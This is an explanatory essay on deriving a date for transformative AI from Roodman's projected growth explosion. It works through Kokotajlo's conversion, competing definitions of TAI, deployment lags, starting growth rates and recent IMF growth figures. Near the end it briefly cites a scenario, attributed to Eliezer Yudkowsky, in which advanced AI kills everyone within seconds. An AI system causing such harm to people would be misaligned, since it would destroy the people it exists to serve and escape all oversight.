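# From a projected growth explosion to a date for transformative AI

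## The two dates and the steps between them

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution. Some attempts to date its arrival start from computers and what they can do, while others start from economic history. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The median year in which the fitted model reaches infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman treats it as a paradox, but growth anywhere near that fast would need a cause, and AI is the obvious candidate. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo calculated that the AI would have to exist by 2037, but advised against relying on that date.

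The year 2047 belongs to a curve and the year 2037 to a technology. Getting from one to the other takes several assumptions.

### Growth that speeds up

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In 1990 dollars, Roodman puts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, or about $400 for each of 4 million people, and at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

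Under exponential growth the growth rate stays fixed. An economy that grows 2.5% a year doubles about every 28 years, and after 40 years it is about 2.7 times its original size. Under hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to output. If it starts at the same 2.5% a year, output follows

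Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − t/40)

where Y₀ is output at the start and t is the time in years. Output doubles after 20 years, again after 10 more, then after 5, then after 2.5. These intervals add up to 40 years, and at year 40 the denominator is zero and output is infinite. The date at which a fitted hyperbolic curve reaches infinity is its explosion date.

People fit such curves because growth has sped up. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, observes that annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson's preferred explanation is a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. The human population was output-bottlenecked, meaning that it grew whenever the economy produced more, until around 1880, when people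 began to have fewer children as output rose. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady 2% or so a year. If AI systems could do the work of people, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas, and the loop would resume.

An explosion date is the date at which a fitted curve reaches infinity, and nobody should expect the real quantity to do the same. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Actual growth soon fell below the projection. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

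Growth could become very fast. Davidson uses "explosive growth" for GWP growth of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years and is about 14 times as large after ten, compared with about a third larger at 3%. The growth date is the first year in which actual growth passes a stated threshold, such as 30%. It comes before the explosion date. In the toy economy above, annual growth reaches 30% about three years and four months before output goes to infinity. The capability date is when AI able to cause such growth first exists, whether or not anyone uses it widely.

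### From capability to recorded output

After developers finish an AI system that could speed up the world economy, its effect will appear in growth figures only once firms adopt it, their use of it raises production, and statisticians record the increase. A volume of papers from a conference that the US National Bureau of Economic Research held at Stanford in September 2025 covers all of these steps. Its editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarise the findings in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*.

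The deployment lag is the time between a capability first existing and its wide use in production. In the volume's opening paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model advanced AI as a sudden supply of genius that employers underuse in the short run. Geniuses are most valuable for solving non-routine problems, but most firms have arranged their work so that such problems seldom need solving, and managers are slow to rearrange it.

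Wide use need not raise output at once, either. Ben Jones shows that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation. Any task that production still needs but nobody has automated is a weak link that limits total output, however good the AI is at everything else. Kokotajlo argues more concretely that speeding up the world economy may mean designing and testing many new products and robots, then building the factories and chip plants to mass-produce them, while competing with established firms that paid their fixed costs long ago.

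The next step is recording the growth in GDP statistics. Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP, a measure designed for an industrial economy, misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. The measurement gap is the difference between what AI adds to production or welfare and what GDP statistics record. This gap is an amount, but it can make recorded growth cross a threshold later than true growth does. If the gap is large and lasting, recorded growth may never cross the threshold.

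Put together, the steps give a simple formula:

capability date = growth date − total lag

The total lag is the deployment lag, plus the time from wide use to higher output, plus any delay before that output appears in recorded growth. As a made-up example, suppose recorded growth first passes 30% in 2050 and these steps take five years, three years and one year. The AI would then have first existed in 2041. If the total lag could be anywhere from three to fifteen years, the capability date could be anywhere from 2035 to 2047. Uncertainty about the growth date would widen that range further.

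The formula is bookkeeping rather than a theory. The steps overlap, since some firms adopt a technology while others are still building the plants it needs. The lag also need not be constant. AI might shorten it by helping to design the factories and reorganize the work.

The total lag can also be negative, because the AI that pushes growth over the formula's threshold may fall short of its standard for AI. Suppose the threshold is 10% growth and the standard is a system that beats the best human experts at everything they can do from a computer. Weaker systems, spread across the economy, might bring about 10% growth in 2035, with the expert-beating system following in 2038, which makes the lag minus three years. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described a somewhat similar sequence in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She expects expert-beating AI in the early 2030s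 and thinks narrower and weaker systems will probably have changed and accelerated the world by then, though she puts no growth figure on that earlier change.

### A capability in units of growth

Whether the lag can be negative depends on how one defines transformative AI (TAI). Kokotajlo takes Cotra's definition to be standard. It comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. The report defines TAI as software that would cause a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy if it were "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it".

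The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution. Cotra explained in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that growth was roughly 0.1% a year before it and roughly 1% after. Growth is now 2–3% a year, so ten times faster means 20–30%. Earlier, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she had given the same standard as a doubling time, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

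Under the profitability clause, whether AI systems count as transformative depends on what they could do to the economy, not on whether growth has actually risen. In the 2022 interview, Cotra asked listeners to imagine that developers sell their systems in a free market and that buyers use them wherever they are profitable. If growth would then rise tenfold, the systems are transformative, even if the developers in fact keep them back, say for military advantage, and the growth never happens. With Filan, she asked whether the economy would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating if the model were dropped into today's world. Open Philanthropy likewise wrote, in explaining its own use of the term, that it did not necessarily expect impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution to occur within its forecast period.

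The clause sets the deployment lag to zero by assumption. Cotra's definition dates a capability and measures it by the growth it would cause if deployed.

The definition still takes price into account. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level system so large that each hour of its thinking costs $10,000. Hardly any employer would profit from using it, so by Cotra's standard it is not yet transformative. It is less clear how the definition treats construction time. If a system could raise output only after five years of building robots and power plants, the clause removes the delay caused by hesitant managers but not the five years of construction, unless "everywhere" includes workplaces that do not exist yet. The definition also leaves little room for a negative lag, in which growth comes before TAI. Cotra allows a collection of systems to count as well as a single one, so if many modest programs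 together pushed growth to 30%, they would be TAI. Growth could come first only if something other than AI caused it, or if the threshold for growth were lower than the one in the definition.

Davidson's report drops the clause, restating Cotra's TAI as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year. This definition requires the growth to happen, so TAI could exist in a year of 3% growth under Cotra's wording but not under Davidson's. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines TAI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Forecasters who use different definitions can therefore give different years for TAI even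 if they expect the same developments.

### Definitions by task performance

Other definitions leave out growth and specify what the AI can do. Our World in Data distinguishes human-level AI, which is defined by capabilities, from transformative AI, which is defined by impact. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by capabilities, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, also uses a capability milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company has reached it when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

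Researchers can check milestones like these, at least roughly, by looking at what the systems do, whereas they can't test for tenfold growth in a laboratory. But a task-based date implies nothing definite about the economy. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said informed views of AGI's peak effect ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year. These views differ partly because people use "AGI" loosely. Cotra described a panel of about ten people, seven or eight of whom thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed some of them on the tension between these views, they retreated to a much milder idea of AGI.

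Cotra's work has moved between the two kinds of definition. She told Filan that she had defined TAI by impact to avoid arguments about its form, such as whether it would be one program or many, but that this made the definition less concrete. For the forecast, she used the year in which the computation to train a single transformative model would become affordable as a stand-in. Two years after the report, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) lowered the bar. She thought that automating most of the tasks in machine-learning research might be enough, because much faster AI research would soon produce systems that could automate the rest of science.

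Her most recent proposal, published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, deliberately brings deployment back in. She suggested forecasting a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with the chips, robots and power supply they depend on, that could keep copying themselves if every human died. Capable software would not be enough if people still built and ran the power plants. Cotra accepts that this milestone depends on deployment because she doubts that adoption within the AI industry would trail the raw capability by more than a couple of years. That industry is unusually eager to adopt AI, so its deployment lag is little guide to the lag in hospitals or on farms.

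### What the conversion depends on

Whether the date of transformative AI can be inferred from the date of a growth explosion depends on three questions. The first is how long the total lag between them is. The usual comparisons are steam and electricity, general-purpose technologies that spread widely, kept improving and prompted further inventions. The lag could be long if AI follows their pattern, or short if AI speeds up its own adoption.

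The second is whether very fast growth or the AI in question comes first, which determines whether the lag is positive or negative. The order also matters for safety, because Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with the point of no return, after which people can do little more to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks it may well arrive before growth picks up.

The third is what the growth trend constrains. A curve through past output doesn't show what will cause the next acceleration. Cotra pointed out in 2022 that the acceleration such a curve projects could come from something other than AI, such as mind uploading, in which human minds run on computers. The trend might limit when transformative AI can arrive, or only what AI does to the economy once it exists.

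## Converting a fitted growth curve into an AI date

Roodman projects a growth explosion in 2047 but gives no date for transformative AI (TAI). Kokotajlo derived one from that projection with a ruler and a chart, and the arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand. The resulting date depends somewhat on how one defines TAI and heavily on how fast the world economy is growing at the start. The curve's growth rate was already far off in 2020.

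### The equation behind 2047

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, sets out the model in full. Without its random shocks and a very small term for depreciation, it comes down to

g = aYᵇ

where g is the growth rate of world output, Y is the level of output, and a and b are constants that Roodman estimates from the data. The exponent b measures how strongly growth responds to size. A value of 0 gives exponential growth, and a value of 1 gives the hyperbolic growth of the earlier toy economy. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

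The shocks occur at every moment and their effects persist, so an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel also delays whatever people would have built with it. Over thousands of years, they matter a great deal. Of twenty simulated histories that Roodman started in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. The shocks matter much less from 2019 onwards, because output is by then so large that the deterministic part of the equation outweighs them. Under the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

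Growth passes 30% a year some time before the explosion. Davidson points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that this rate is ten times the average since 1900. Davidson calculates that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of at least one year of such growth by 2043.

### Kokotajlo's ruler

Kokotajlo worked from Roodman's chart of 10,000 simulated futures, all starting from output in 2019. A black line marks the median output in each year, and each grey band contains 5% of the futures.

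He first judged by eye that the black line reaches ten times the 2019 level around 2040, give or take a year. He then measured how far the line climbs between 2037 and 2040. On the logarithmic scale, the climb covered about a ninth of the distance between the marks for 1,000 and 1,000,000. Those marks are three factors of ten apart, so the climb was about a third of one factor of ten, which multiplies output by about 2.15, or roughly one doubling.

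Cotra's report defines TAI such that if developers produce it in year Y, and people use the software wherever it is profitable, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4. A doubling between 2037 and 2040, which means growth of 26% a year, meets that standard, and Kokotajlo concluded that TAI arrives around 2037 on the median path. Because he dated the AI to the start of the doubling, the calculation allows no time for deployment.

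He treated the faster futures more roughly. Output is close to infinite by 2040 in about 20% of the projected futures and by 2037 in about 10%. From this he inferred a 20% chance of TAI by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2027, though he said the inference was perhaps too hasty. In effect he subtracted ten years from each date, the same gap as between 2047 and 2037.

None of these readings is exact to the year. The ruler gives output of about $340 trillion in 2037, whereas the straight line that Roodman fitted to the historical data, with no shocks, reaches $500 trillion in that year. At that stage, the line climbs from the lower figure to the higher in little more than two years. The black line joins the middle values for each year, which come from different simulations in different years, so growth along it need not match growth in a typical run. This may partly explain why Davidson's date for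 30% growth, 2043, is somewhat later than the one the ruler gives.

Kokotajlo did the exercise out of curiosity. He advised against relying on the date because the model's only input is world output, and he preferred forecasts such as Cotra's that use evidence about AI itself. The model seemed useful to him for answering people who say that TAI would be unprecedented or would break with every historical trend. He also disagreed with the definition of TAI he was using, since the point of no return could come several years before or after TAI as defined.

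### The time left before the explosion

A formula can replace the ruler. If output grows at the rate aYᵇ, then the quantity Y⁻ᵇ falls by the same amount, ab, every year. Output becomes infinite when Y⁻ᵇ reaches zero, which takes Y⁻ᵇ/(ab) years. Since g = aYᵇ, this is the same as

time left = 1 / (b·g)

Here g is a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of one plus annual growth, so 7% a year becomes 0.0677. With b equal to 1 and a continuous rate of 2.5%, the formula gives 40 years, as in the toy economy. If growth doubles when output rises 3.5-fold, b is ln 2 / ln 3.5, or about 0.553. An economy growing at 7% in 2020 then has 1/(0.553 × 0.0677) years left, or a little under 27, which puts the explosion in 2047.

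This simplified calculation leaves out the shocks and treats b as known, so it gives a single date instead of the spread of dates that Roodman's model gives. It still reproduces the main features of the chart. Output on the smooth curve passes ten times its 2019 level in about 2039, within the margin that Kokotajlo allowed.

The choice of threshold also matters in the formula, because each year added to the permitted doubling time moves the AI date about three years earlier. On the smooth curve, output doubles whenever the time left before the explosion shrinks by a factor of 2ᵇ, or about 1.47, so a doubling that takes D years begins about 3.14 × D years before the explosion. With the explosion fixed at 2047, a three-year doubling begins about 9.4 years earlier, in 2037, which is Kokotajlo's date. A four-year doubling begins about 12.6 years earlier, in 2034. Cotra's wording allows four years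 for the doubling, so on a strict reading the converted date should have been 2034. Elsewhere she has given two and a half years, which leads to 2039.

Thresholds based on annual growth behave the same way. Growth reaches 10% in 2028, about 19 years before the explosion, 20% in 2037, about ten years before, and 30% in 2040, about seven years before. Two people who accept the same curve and explosion date could therefore disagree by 12 years about when AI must arrive, because one has 10% growth in mind and the other 30%.

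### Seven per cent growth in 2020

All of these dates start from 7% growth in 2020, far above the world economy's actual growth rate. Davidson found that 7% was the model's median projection for 2020, even after fitting to output data through 2019. The projection is this high because growth in the equation depends on the level of output and not directly on recent growth. World output in 2020 was far above its average for the twentieth century, when growth was around 3%, so the equation gives a figure well above 3%.

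Output in the leading economies was growing at about 2% a year, but the model starts at 7%. The growth rate has to double 1.8 times to get from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%, which is within Cotra's range for TAI. The model therefore starts halfway there in doublings but much further along in years, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On the smooth curve, growth takes about 65 years to climb from 2% to 7% and about 18 more to reach 24%.

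Davidson adjusted the model to start from more realistic growth rates. One method multiplies growth at every step by two-sevenths, so it starts at 2%, and the median date for 30% growth moves to 2110. A second method also starts at 2% and gives dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on a timescale that Davidson chose arbitrarily. Starting from 3.5%, roughly the average growth of world output over the previous 20 years, gives about 2075. The simplified formula gives a date a few years earlier in each case.

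| Growth in 2020 | Explosion (formula) | 30% growth (formula) | 30% growth (Davidson's median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2047 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 2073 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2111 | 2104 | 2110 or later |

The AI date from Kokotajlo's conversion shifts with the explosion date. If AI must exist when a three-year doubling begins, the AI date is about 2063 if the curve starts at 3.5% growth and about 2102 if it starts at 2%.

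The exponent affects the explosion date much less than the starting growth rate does. If growth starts at 7%, raising the exponent from 0.45 to 0.65, which spans two standard errors either side of Roodman's estimate, moves the explosion only from 2053 to 2043. Correcting the starting rate moves it by 26 or 64 years.

It is harder to say which starting rate is right. The 3.5% figure is for the whole world, but part of that growth comes from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, which cannot go on forever. The 2% figure covers only countries that have no one left to catch up with. Davidson called both methods hacky and did not claim that they improve the model, since the last few decades may have been unusually slow, in which case a correction based on them goes too far. Even so, he would give the adjusted versions more weight than the original when judging growth over the next few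 decades from past growth alone. He also objects that the original assumes the loop from output to population, which no longer operates.

### Other data and other models

The date also depends on which data Roodman uses. The preferred fit begins in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950. Extending the data back to one million BCE gives a median explosion year of 2041, and also using annual data after 1950 gives 2060. Roodman's reason for avoiding the annual figures is that short-term swings around the trend can make growth look less responsive to size than it is. Applying the three-year doubling rule to these two fits, each with its own exponent, gives TAI dates of about 2032 and 2050.

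Errors in the ancient data have a modest effect on the projected date. The early estimates could easily be wrong by half or more, so Roodman shifted the whole series down and then up to reflect its uncertainty, adjusting the oldest figures most. The median moved only to 2050 with the downward shift and to 2043 with the upward one.

A different model of economic history gives a much later date. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed forecasts of transformative and general AI made up to 2022, including one that builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson described history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. The forecast estimates how many times the economy should double before the next mode begins, and puts the median date for AI after 2100, with a 10% chance by 2042. It also requires an explicit assumption about the probability that AI will bring about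 the next mode, which Kokotajlo's conversion implicitly sets to one.

Epoch AI left Roodman's work out of the review because it contains no explicit forecast of AI. If included, the converted date of 2037 would have been the earliest model-based median by 15 years, ahead of 2052 in Cotra's 2020 report. The other forecasts based on broad historical patterns all had medians after 2100. Such methods therefore don't generally produce early dates, and the 2037 date depends a good deal on the form of Roodman's equation.

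### A date that keeps moving

The projected explosion date has moved later as new data have come in. When Roodman fitted the model only to data through 2000, the median explosion date was 2031, 31 years away. With data through 2019, it was 2047, or 28 years away, only three years closer than it had been 19 years earlier. Fitting the model to the economist Brad De Long's alternative series for world output, which also ended in 2000, gave an explosion date of 2022.

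Kokotajlo saw the same pattern over a longer period. Throughout the twentieth century, the model's projected explosion fell in the first half of the twenty-first, but in the last few decades the date kept moving later, which reminded him of the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. Von Foerster and colleagues' date for infinite population has passed, and Roodman's model, when fitted to population instead of output, gives a median explosion date of 2175.

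With a and b held fixed, the projected date slips whenever the economy grows more slowly than the equation requires. Each calendar year shortens the time left, measured in years, by actual growth divided by required growth. If the equation requires 7% growth and the economy grows by 3%, a year of waiting brings the explosion about five months closer, so the projected date moves about seven months later. Under steady growth of 3%, the time left would halve roughly every 42 years but never reach zero.

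The table below compares growth on the smooth curve that starts at 7% and explodes in 2047 (middle column) with recorded growth since 2019. The recorded figures through 2024 come from the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the IMF's October outlook, as given in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), and the 2026 figure is still a forecast.

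| Year | Smooth curve to 2047 | Recorded world growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.0% | −2.7% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| 2026 | 9.1% | 3.1% (forecast) |

Growth came close to the curve only in 2021, when the world was recovering from the pandemic, and it averaged 1.9% a year over 2020 and 2021 together. Some of the shortfall is due to the pandemic, which shrank output in 2020, and to war in 2026, which disrupted oil and gas shipments and pushed up energy prices. But from 2022 to 2025, growth stayed between 3.3% and 3.8%, less than half the curve's rate. Over all seven years, the curve rises by 71%, while the world economy grew by about 23%, or 3.0% a year.

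Davidson's adjusted starting rates fit better. A smooth curve that starts at 3.5% rises by 29% over the same seven years, and one that starts at 2% rises by 15%. The actual rise was 23%, which is between the two. But there is little evidence of the acceleration that both curves predict. The 3.5% curve should have reached 4% by 2026, and growth in that year was nearer 3%. The IMF expects 3.4% in 2027, according to Fortune, and in April it projected 3.1% for 2031, when the curve to 2047 would require about 12%.

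The growth curves behind Kokotajlo's early dates look even less plausible. The 10% chance of TAI by 2027 came from a smooth curve that explodes in 2037, which would have the world economy growing by about 18% in 2026. The 20% chance by 2030 came from one that explodes in 2040, which would require growth of about 14% in 2026. A large shock could still put the economy on such a path, but no gradual acceleration has done so. This counts against the probabilities insofar as they are derived from the growth curve. It does not rule out TAI by 2030, because Cotra's definition does not require the growth to happen.

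Using 2026 output in the simplified formula, with a and b unchanged, moves the explosion from 2047 to about 2051. Refitting the curve would probably move it later still, since b fell from 0.595 to 0.552 when Roodman extended the data from 2000 to 2019. Starting instead from 3.1% growth in 2026 puts the explosion in about 2085, compared with 2073 when starting from 3.5% in 2020.

The model's errors come in long runs, which affects how to correct it. Roodman tested each observation against a version of the model fitted only to earlier data. If the model were right, actual output would land high in the projected range about as often as low, in no particular order. Instead, output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low in the range for all four observations since 1990. The model did not predict how fast output would grow during the Industrial Revolution or how steady growth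 would be in recent decades.

Kokotajlo concluded from this record that anyone who insists on using the model should push the median well back from 2037, because the current slow run will probably continue for a while. They should also widen the range, because fast runs have happened before and one could begin at any time. The figures since 2020 support the first conclusion. The second rests mainly on a single fast run, in the nineteenth century, and doesn't indicate when another might start. Kokotajlo suggested that TAI might start the next one. In that case, the date of TAI has to be estimated from evidence about AI, and the growth curve follows from that date.

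## What a growth forecast implies about when AI arrives

Suppose someone knew the year in which world growth would first reach 30%. They would still need an argument to get from that year to a date for transformative AI (TAI). The usual one runs as follows:

1. World growth will reach 30% a year by some date.
2. Only AI could make the economy grow that fast.
3. So AI able to do it will exist by that date.

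Davidson has come across this reasoning and considers it unreliable. One problem is that the growth date moves from 2043 to 2110 or later when the model starts from realistic growth. The argument also has weaknesses that would remain even if the growth date were right.

### Could something other than AI cause it?

Roodman's equation does not include AI. He brings it in only when interpreting the result, as the "most plausible" channel for another economic explosion, which leaves room for others. Kokotajlo goes further in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), where he considers space mining, fusion power and 3D printing and thinks it unlikely that any of them will speed up world growth in the next twenty years or so.

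The arithmetic supports him. Even if cheap fusion power doubled world output over 20 years, it would add only about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth during that period and nothing after that. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives a reason to expect a smaller gain. A tractor has thousands of parts, each of which may rely on dozens of technologies, so even a spectacular improvement in one part usually improves the tractor only slightly.

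Catch-up growth in poor countries also falls short of 30% a year. Davidson points out in his Open Philanthropy report that China never sustained more than 10% a year, even while copying technology that richer countries had already developed. The claim that only AI could produce such growth is therefore easier to defend for 30% than for 10%.

Davidson takes more seriously anything that would restart the loop in which more output leads to more people, and more people to more ideas. His examples are human cloning and a return to output-driven population growth. Both would be slow. A cloned child needs about two decades to grow up, and for the workforce to grow by 30% a year, it would have to multiply 190-fold in that time. Ordinary births would be slower still. If every woman had eight surviving children and a generation lasted 28 years, the population would grow by about 5% a year. More people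 would also have more ideas, but productivity would still have to supply most of the other 25 percentage points of growth. Fertility has actually been falling, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to UN figures that Roodman cites.

Copying adults would avoid the wait. In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, imagines a machine that instantly produces a second copy of anyone who walks in. He argues that this alone could lead to unprecedented growth, because the copies would have ideas, the ideas would raise productivity, and the extra output would pay for more copies. The nearest realistic equivalent is mind uploading, also called brain emulation, which could cause explosive growth without anyone designing an artificial mind. Whether it counts as an exception depends on the definition of TAI. An emulation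 is software, so it arguably meets Cotra's wording, although she gave mind uploading as an example of something other than AI.

There may also be causes that nobody has thought of. Hanson describes past jumps in growth as abrupt and seemingly unheralded, and few people in 1700 would have named steam engines and factories as the cause of the next one. The possibility of an unknown cause matters more over long periods. Kokotajlo's list of failed candidates is good evidence about the period to 2040, when explosive growth looks least likely. If explosive growth begins closer to 2110, people have 84 years to invent something else that could cause it.

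### A minimum without a maximum

The argument can be restated in probabilities. If AI causes explosive growth, it must exist before the growth does, so for any year t

P(AI by t) ≥ P(explosive growth by t) × P(AI is the cause, given such growth)

Roodman's unadjusted model gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043. If AI has a 90% chance of being the cause, the chance of AI by 2043 is at least 45%. It could be as high as 100%, because AI might exist by 2043 without having caused explosive growth by then, and the growth forecast doesn't give the probability of that.

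Davidson reports an 80% range of 2034 to 2065 for the model's first year of 30% growth, which gives minimums for two more years.

| Year | Chance of 30% growth by then | Minimum chance of AI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 10% | 9% |
| 2043 | 50% | 45% |
| 2065 | 90% | 81% |

These minimums fall quickly if growth is expected later. Someone who expects 30% growth around 2110 might give it a 2% chance of happening by 2043, and the minimum for AI by 2043 is then 1.8%. That barely limits the forecast for AI, since a 5% chance and a 95% chance both satisfy it. Correcting the growth date therefore removes a reason to expect AI early without showing that it will come late.

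Inferring the chance of AI from a growth forecast can give a figure well below the forecaster's own, as Davidson's forecast shows. The Open Philanthropy report gives a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century, and a chance of more than one in three that it would then do so. Multiplying the two gives a chance of explosive growth of more than 10%. Someone who saw only that figure, and knew that AI was the sole possible cause, could infer a chance of AI of at least 10%, a third of Davidson's starting figure. The inference would also be circular, because the growth forecast was itself calculated from an AI forecast.

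AI without explosive growth is a serious possibility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises Davidson's models, among others, for depending on a knife edge. In the simple model it discusses, output depends on accumulated inputs raised to a power. If the power is slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth stays finite, while above 1 output heads towards infinity. Strictly, steady growth is the knife edge, because it requires a power of exactly 1, and Davidson makes that point against models of steady growth. But the criticism still shows that a small difference in the power can determine whether AI leads to explosive growth.

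Growth might also never rise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario based on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until advanced AI kills everyone within seconds. In that scenario, the arrival of transformative AI could be dated by its capabilities but not by its effect on growth.

### What steady growth rules out

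People also infer from slow growth forecasts that AI will arrive late. This requires assuming a maximum lag between TAI and the growth it causes. Suppose the chance of 30% growth by 2053 is 5%. If TAI always led to 30% growth within ten years, the chance of TAI by 2043 could be at most 5%. If it did so only a third of the time, the limit would rise to 15%. If it did so one time in twenty, the growth forecast would put no limit on the chance of TAI by 2043.

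Davidson's report argues that strong evidence for 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. This follows from the report's definition of transformative AI, which requires explosive growth to happen, but not from Cotra's definition.

Kokotajlo lists several versions of the argument that he has heard and rejects. One is that growth has stagnated for a century, so TAI is very unlikely. Another is that TAI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be raising growth. A third is that anyone who gives TAI a 50% chance by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to 8% growth by 2025.

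That last year has now passed. NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* put 2025 growth at 2.7% and forecast roughly the same rate through 2027. The IMF's figure is 3.5%, mainly because it gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. Neither is close to 8%, so anyone who accepted the reasoning should now think TAI by 2032 much less likely.

Steady growth in 2025 is direct evidence only about the past. If the lag between TAI and faster growth is never more than ten years, this steady growth shows that TAI did not exist in 2015, which nobody disputes. A conclusion about 2032 also requires assuming that growth would rise gradually in the years before TAI, as weaker systems automated part of the economy.

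Signs of an explosion might show up in other statistics before they show up in total output. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in US data on productivity, wages, investment and capital's share of income, ending in 2014. As Davidson describes the results, five of seven tests pointed away from an explosion, and the other two showed movement towards one so slow that simple extrapolation put it around 2100. Davidson took these results as a reason to think explosive growth less likely by 2040, but not between 2050 and 2100. The lower probability for 2040 applies to TAI as well only if the lag between TAI and explosive growth is short.

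### The loop that stopped

Davidson's deeper objection is that Roodman's model assumes a feedback loop that no longer operates. Roodman illustrates the loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit of each input. Twice as many workers, machines and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles output again, to four units, because every factory can use the same idea at once. The next generation can reinvest four times as much, so each input rises from two units to six, and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold the generation before.

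The example relies on labour growing with output, as it did until about 1880. Capital, skills and technology still grow with output, but they may not be enough.

A calculation with Roodman's numbers shows how much labour matters. Each input has an exponent that measures how strongly output responds when people reinvest more in that input. Growth speeds up if the exponents of the inputs that grow with output add up to more than 1. For illustration, Roodman gives capital, skills and labour 0.3 each, and the remaining 0.1 to natural resources, which are fixed. Technology gets harder to improve as it advances. Roodman's estimate from US data for 1930–2015 implies that doubling it takes about 16 times as much cumulative investment, which gives an exponent of 0.25.

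| Period | Inputs that grow with output | Total | Does growth speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | Capital, skills, technology, labour | 1.15 | Yes |
| Since about 1880 | Capital, skills, technology | 0.85 | No |
| If AI can replace workers | Capital, skills, technology, AI labour | 1.15 | Yes |

With a total of 0.85, the economy can still grow, but lasting growth has to come from something outside the loop, such as a rising number of researchers. Davidson assigns about a 75% probability to this kind of explanation for the steady growth of the past century. This explanation also implies that economic growth will slow as population growth slows, unless AI prevents this.

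The result depends on how hard ideas are to find. In simulations, Roodman assumes technology is easier to improve, with an exponent of about 0.67. The total without labour is then 1.27, and growth speeds up even if the population is fixed. Davidson accepts that this is possible in principle but thinks such values conflict with a century in which growth did not speed up.

There is some independent evidence that population used to matter in this way. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island off Tasmania. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. Davidson finds this persuasive but notes that most research on very long-run growth instead emphasises a one-off transformation around the Industrial Revolution.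 Data from before 1500 are too poor to settle this. If the one-off explanation is right, a smooth curve through the whole period is an even worse guide to the next acceleration.

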